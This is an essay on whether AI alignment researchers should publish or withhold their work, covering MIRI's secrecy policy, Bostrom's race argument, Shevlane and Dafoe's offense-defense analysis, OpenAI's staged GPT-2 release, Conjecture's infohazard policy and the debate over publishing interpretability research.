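- In *I Would Have Solved Alignment* (2023), a LessWrong contributor argued that alignment researchers who hold back their work do more harm than good.

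### Openness and the race to build advanced AI

Bostrom considered two problems that very advanced AI would raise. The control problem is roughly what MIRI calls alignment, and the political problem is how to ensure that the people such AI empowers use it for the common good. His main worry was that openness would make the competition to build it tighter.

If every developer can use the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front at the end of the race. Bostrom supposed that a developer needed six more months to build and test its controls after the rest of the system was ready. With a year's lead, it could take that time and still finish first, but with a two-month lead, it would have to let a less careful rival overtake it. A close race would also put a developer at a disadvantage if its safety measures made its system slower.

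MIRI was not building AGI, so it had no lead of its own to protect. The argument supports its plan to choose whom to tell, because sharing an insight only with a careful frontrunner would widen that frontrunner's lead. But in 2017 Yudkowsky thought no adequate project existed.

Bostrom and Soares disagreed about whether openness was safe while advanced AI was still far off. Bostrom thought it did little harm then, because whatever developers published early would probably have spread by the final stage anyway, so a project could start open and close later. Soares thought a distant AGI made publishing dangerous. Bostrom expected a little more openness to speed up AI only modestly, and he gave this effect little weight. That is reasonable for ordinary research, which somebody else would soon have published, but Soares was worried about an idea that might otherwise stay undiscovered for decades.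 Their disagreement therefore depends on how soon others would have found MIRI's insights.

Bostrom also called openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good", at least if it did not spill over too much into other kinds of openness. MIRI worried about that spillover. If alignment insights resemble probability theory, nobody can publish a safety technique without also disclosing other kinds of knowledge.

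Bostrom noted that secrecy keeps out criticism that could make a system safer, but also criticism that could make it more powerful, so the two effects seem to cancel out. He then suggested that safety work might lose more, because developers can easily fool themselves about whether a system is safe but get plenty of objective feedback on whether it works. Outsiders may also be more willing to work on safety, because everyone benefits from it. He added that this point about motives might be reversed for an exceptionally altruistic and safety-minded group, because outsiders could dilute its focus.

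MIRI could claim to be such a group, but it was still vulnerable to self-deception, and its research gave it less objective feedback than most.

Bostrom's paper also shows how much MIRI relied on other people's openness. He argued that if all developers kept everything secret, each would have to make every necessary discovery itself, and small groups would have much worse odds than their size suggests. MIRI was a small group, and it could draw on the boom in deep learning only because others published. The policy would have served MIRI less well if every AI laboratory had adopted it.

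### Who gains when researchers publish?

Supporters of openness often say that publishing a danger helps people defend against it. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examined when this is true. They broke the question into steps:

1. Would the people who might misuse the knowledge get it anyway, by discovering it or hearing about it?
2. If not, could they understand and apply it once they read it?
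3. Would defenders have known about the problem already, and would publication lead more people to work on it?
4. Does a good defence exist, and can people put it in place cheaply?

Software flaws do well on this test. Hackers would probably find them anyway, and a company can often write a fix within weeks and send it to every user over the internet. Locks do much worse. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and no simple remedy short of replacing the system was completely effective.

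Shevlane and Dafoe thought the weaknesses that AI exploits were often hard to fix, like flaws in locks. Criminals had used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, and no patch can stop people from recognising each other by voice. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would, on balance, make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases. They did not consider the other benefits of open science, so this was not a case for general secrecy.

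The first two steps led them to a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, where people are skilled enough to use an idea but not skilled enough to find it. A publication helps these people most. Code helps groups that could not write it themselves, the numbers inside a trained model help groups that cannot afford to train one, and a deep insight helps the strongest groups if even they would have missed it. MIRI was withholding insights, so if its ideas were as rare as it hoped, publishing them would have helped the leading AI developers most.

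Shevlane and Dafoe's paper mainly concerns deliberate misuse, while MIRI feared that well-meaning researchers would build something they could not control. The paper discusses accidents briefly in an appendix, where Shevlane and Dafoe suggested that developers could protect people from accidents by fixing the technology itself, possibly before publishing. For MIRI, fixing the technology meant solving alignment. Until somebody did that, publishing would offer little immediate protection, though it might help others find the solution.

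They also rejected the common argument, which Yudkowsky had complained about in 2017, that a paper does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. In their view, researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This rule makes sense if other groups are likely to follow it too. A small institute that follows it alone gains only the delay it can cause by itself, so MIRI still needed to know how soon others would find its ideas.

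### Rules at OpenAI and Conjecture

OpenAI predicted in its charter that it would publish less, and GPT-2 was the first prominent test of that prediction. OpenAI feared that people would use the larger versions to mass-produce fake reviews, comments and news, so it released the trained models in stages. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security, where researchers tell a software maker about a flaw before they tell the public.

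OpenAI's critics also borrowed arguments from computer security. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first objected that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he accepted that they were, but argued that researchers needed access to guard against misuse. Aaron Gokaslan, one of two master's students who reproduced GPT-2, pointed out that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw, while OpenAI waited several months.

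Shevlane and Dafoe doubted these comparisons because a month may be long enough to repair a program but not to change how much people trust what they read. Their point also weakens OpenAI's position, since a delay of several months wouldn't be long enough either.

Conjecture, which also described its publication model as non-disclosure by default, made a choice much closer to MIRI's. Conjecture's *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022) sorts projects into secret, private and public. The table compares it with the other two decisions:

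| | MIRI, 2018 | OpenAI's GPT-2, 2019 | Conjecture, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the decision covers | Most research results | The larger trained versions of one model | Information that could speed up progress towards AGI |
| Who decides | MIRI, by an explicit decision to release | OpenAI | The project's leader and a coordinator, initially chief executive Connor Leahy |
| Who outside may know | Anyone from the general public to a few trusted groups, depending on the result | The public, in stages | Listed individuals for secret projects, and listed groups for private ones |

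Anyone at Conjecture could ask for a project to start as secret, and the coordinator had to justify a refusal. The company didn't want staff to lose social standing because of secrecy. Staff could generally say that they had secret projects but nothing more about them, which is the arrangement Jessica Taylor thought MIRI should have had in 2017. Anyone who broke the rules on purpose, including senior managers, would lose their job.

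Releasing information was much harder. A secret project could become private only if every member and the coordinator agreed. To make it public, every member had to agree again, and Conjecture also wanted approval from a strong majority of a group of trusted outsiders. It was considering Yudkowsky and Christiano, among others, for this group.

One reader who commented on the policy worried, reasonably, about making these decisions by consensus. If each member has an independent 90% chance of agreeing to a release, a project with 5 members has a 59% chance of unanimity, and one with 20 members has a 12% chance. The reader also warned that outside reviewers can stretch a decision from days to months, and that a chief executive who alone knows every secret has nobody to discuss strategy with. They proposed that a second person should know everything, and that the coordinator should answer some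 requests within hours. Another reader complained that the document explained the process but not how to judge whether an idea is dangerous.

Conjecture gave its staff rules for when outsiders find the same ideas. If an outsider mentions an idea related to a secret project, an employee may find out how far that person has got but may not discuss the idea. This protects the secret, but the outsider misses a warning from one of the few people who have thought about the danger. If the outsider is talking about the idea in public, the employee may bring up the risk, but only if they are confident of giving nothing away.

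According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), safety practices for models that anyone can download differ widely between developers and countries, and developers have no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model this way.

### Sharing what existing systems can do

In 2023 Christiano was encouraging ARC Evals, a team at his non-profit, ARC, to share more of its results. The team tested whether AI systems could do dangerous things, and some people worried that its findings would excite investors and show developers what to improve.

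Christiano thought the benefits of sharing information about what AI models can do were five to ten times as large as the harms, though he called this a wild guess. He argued that laboratories take too few precautions if they underestimate their systems, and that governments respond to the abilities they can see. He also thought published results mostly inform outsiders, because people who work with the models every day already have a good sense of what they can do.

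He also thought that speeding up AI now would slow it down later, because developers would use up the easy improvements sooner. He was writing about language-model agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task in steps. He guessed that if better agents sped up progress by one day, later progress would slow by half a day, and he considered anything from zero to 0.9 days plausible. He also guessed that a day of safety research is worth twice as much once AI is very powerful. On those guesses, society loses one day now and gains half a day worth double, so it breaks even. At 0.9 days it gains nearly twice what it loses, and at zero it gains nothing. He believed the value of time for policy work was rising even faster.

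Soares has described the value of time differently. In his toy model, solving alignment takes 1,000 person-years of work. Many people can share 900 of those, but the other 100 are four projects that each take 25 years, however many people help. If AGI is 26 years away, losing two years leaves too little time to finish those projects, even if researchers get all the other work done in exchange.

Christiano expected researchers to learn most by experimenting on powerful systems once those systems existed, while MIRI wanted to build a theory in advance. Someone who thinks alignment needs a long chain of insights has more reason to worry about speeding up AI, and therefore about publishing.

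Christiano's strongest evidence on rediscovery was chain of thought, in which a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. He said that people came up with the idea independently several times within two months of the release of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, and that OpenAI's staff had discussed it before they trained the model. Even at two discoveries in two months, or about 12 a year, a secret like that would last about a month. It would take 240 outside groups to reach that rate if each found the idea at the 5% yearly rate in the worked example.

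But the idea failed to spread at first, partly because few people had access to GPT-3 and partly because it did not yet work very well. Anyone with access could have found the trick by playing with the model, which was not true of the theories MIRI was working on. Christiano's argument covers test results and the small improvements that researchers can't easily separate from them, not theories like MIRI's, so a person could accept all of it and still agree with MIRI's policy.

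Some LessWrong readers accepted only part of Christiano's argument. One still thought sharing was good overall, but doubted that better agents would make AI safer. Christiano expected agents to work through steps that people could follow, while the reader expected developers to increasingly train agents as a whole, by rewarding good results.

### Publishing research on how neural networks work

Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a trained neural network is computing and how, is a closer test of MIRI's reasoning. Like MIRI's 2017 research directions, it aims to make an AI's thinking visible, but it may also show people how to build better systems. Two alignment researchers set out this dilemma in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023) and asked colleagues for their opinions.

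The two researchers had found little harm from interpretability research so far. As far as they knew, no attempt to make a network more interpretable had made it more capable. But Anthropic's work on induction heads, parts of a language model that help it continue a pattern from earlier in the text, had been a core part of the motivation for two papers on improving AI. The researchers also thought that interpretability might have done little harm only because it was not yet good enough to do much good, and that better tools would probably help with both safety and capabilities.

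A few publications probably cause most of the good and most of the harm, so someone who has safely published five minor results has learned little about the risk of publishing a major one. For the same reason, the fact that machine learning researchers ignored MIRI's work on logical induction is weak evidence of what they would have done with a general alternative to gradient descent.

There is some later evidence that interpretability research benefits capabilities. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* says that sustained study of attention, the mechanism that determines which other words a language model draws on, has led to many fundamental improvements. It defends interpretability, so it counts these improvements as a success. Much of the work was also informal analysis that researchers would do without any interest in safety.

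The two researchers proposed choosing the audience for each result according to its risk. A foundational insight would go first to a few trusted people, while another example of a known finding could go straight to a conference. Work between these extremes would go to LessWrong and its sister site, where an unusually large share of readers care about alignment, or, if less risky, to arXiv. Unlike MIRI's rule, this proposal would make harmless work public from the start.

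Researchers disagreed about whether to do dangerous work at all. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thought people should usually choose a different project if publishing the results would do harm. He considered the indirect effects of basic research too hard to predict to be worth much worry, and thought newcomers worried far too much. Stephen Casper also thought researchers should often avoid dangerous work, and that those who did it should have no financial stake in the results. Soares, in his "walls" argument, instead wanted researchers to follow an idea first and judge its danger later. Nanda's advice works only if people can recognise dangerous projects in advance, which Soares doubted.

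A contributor named Lucius held a view closer to Soares's. He thought that aligning an AI would require understanding language models well enough to write one as good as GPT-2 by hand, and that anyone with that understanding could probably make AI much more powerful. He wanted researchers to set up ways of sharing secrets between organisations before they needed them. Soares said that, if it were up to him, he would create a large interpretability community whose members shared their work freely with each other but not with the rest of the world. In 2018, by contrast, MIRI kept its private ideas mostly within one small institute.

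Some commenters thought the discussion exaggerated the danger of publishing interpretability research. They argued that far fewer people worked on interpretability than on capabilities, so publishing would help interpretability much more. Another objection to secrecy was that interpretability consists partly of software tools, which improve when thousands of people use them, report problems and make small changes. Secrecy does less damage to research that depends on a single great insight. MIRI's deconfusion work was closer to that kind of research, so the objection about tools applies less to MIRI than to most alignment research today.

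### Does caution about timelines do more harm than good?

The LessWrong post *I Would Have Solved Alignment* counts MIRI's policy as an example of "individual withdrawal", in which people who worry about AI leave the field, avoid certain topics or keep their results to themselves while everyone else carries on. The post argues that this could slow AI down only slightly, and would isolate alignment researchers from the people building the systems. It also argues that research that could lead to a safe AGI will necessarily reveal something about how to build AGI, so a researcher who avoids all such work will avoid the most promising ideas.

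MIRI wanted privacy so that its staff could pursue those ideas, not avoid them. The contributor's point about isolation fits MIRI better. If MIRI had succeeded, it would have had to get its theory to AI developers who had never seen the work leading up to it and might not have trusted the theory. The post also treated fear of advancing AI as the only reason for the policy, leaving out the time and attention that Soares hoped to save.

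In the first reply, a reader objected that nobody outside MIRI could tell whether its policy was too cautious, and that the withheld ideas might not be alignment research in any ordinary sense. The reader decided case by case what to publish, and found this stressful but preferred it to a blanket rule.

The same reader argued for withholding ideas that others will certainly find. If an idea is important if true, and developers cannot build AGI without discovering it, a researcher can keep thinking about it in private and discuss it openly once someone else has published it. Rediscovery limits both the harm and the benefit of secrecy, because alignment and capabilities researchers will eventually get the idea at the same time. The argument works best if alignment researchers have little use for the idea until AGI is close. If they need years to build on it, as Soares's toy model implies, the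 wait may hurt them more than it hurts anyone else.

The contributor replied that people should stop weighing timelines against safety and ask only how to reduce the risk. The reader answered that slower progress matters because it gives people more time to work on safety. They agreed about the goal but disagreed about how much a small delay matters. The contributor suspected that fear makes people take vague harms seriously and dismiss equally vague benefits. Fear may well affect some people this way, but that doesn't show which of their estimates are wrong.

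### Commercial secrecy

AI companies have their own reasons to keep research private. Bostrom described the usual economic one, that a company has less reason to pay for research if its competitors can use the results for free. But in 2017 the leading laboratories were still fairly open, partly because talented researchers want to build a reputation by publishing.

By 2023 some companies were giving safety as a reason to publish less. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, suggested in an interview that the industry might have to stop publishing openly, and Anthropic wrote that it rarely published work on capabilities because it did not want to speed up AI progress. Both companies also stood to gain from hiding their methods from rivals, so it is hard for outsiders to tell the two motives apart. A company that wanted only to protect the public would still have good reason to publish its safety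 methods and what its systems can do, either of which it might hide if it wanted only to protect its profits.

Secrecy could help a careful company even if the company's motive is commercial, because it preserves the lead that Bostrom thought a developer would need in order to pause. But the lead makes people safer only if the company uses it to pause.

Secrecy does much of its harm to independent safety researchers. A January 2023 LessWrong post asked in its title whether private AGI research had already made independent safety research ineffective. *I Would Have Solved Alignment* argued that alignment research gets worse without access to the newest systems and the knowledge of the people who build them. The first reader to reply doubted that access matters so much. Access presumably matters most to people who test current systems, and less to theorists like those at MIRI. Shevlane and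 Dafoe raised a separate concern, that outsiders need to see some of what laboratories are doing to hold them to account.

Companies could give outsiders more information without publishing their methods, for example by releasing internal measurements and letting employees talk about how they use their newest models. One objection is that even this would greatly help rivals by showing them which research direction works and giving them a reason to invest. In the worked example, this information would raise *r*.

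MIRI's secrecy did much less damage of this kind. MIRI had no powerful system that outsiders needed to study, and it was public about its goals and its policy, which are among the things Bostrom most wanted developers to be open about.

### From voluntary secrecy to law

*I Would Have Solved Alignment* objected to individuals withdrawing from AI research, but not to other ways of slowing AI down, such as an agreement between the leading companies or a government ban. A ban would also bind people who see no danger. The piece raised the concern that withdrawal would make a ban less likely, because politicians listen to prominent AI researchers and the worried ones would have left the field.

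MIRI has since come to prefer the legal route, and now puts an international agreement ahead of its own research. Unlike MIRI's 2018 policy, such an agreement could restrain outsiders who find a dangerous idea independently, provided governments can notice and stop the people who use it.

Legal limits on AI might not remove the need for secrecy. If governments banned only the building of very powerful systems, a published idea that made such systems cheaper to build would make the ban easier to evade. Governments would then have a reason to restrict research as well, much as the American physicists' voluntary committee of 1940 gradually became a government secrecy regime. MIRI is campaigning for a legal agreement but has so far not treated that as a reason to publish the research it withheld.
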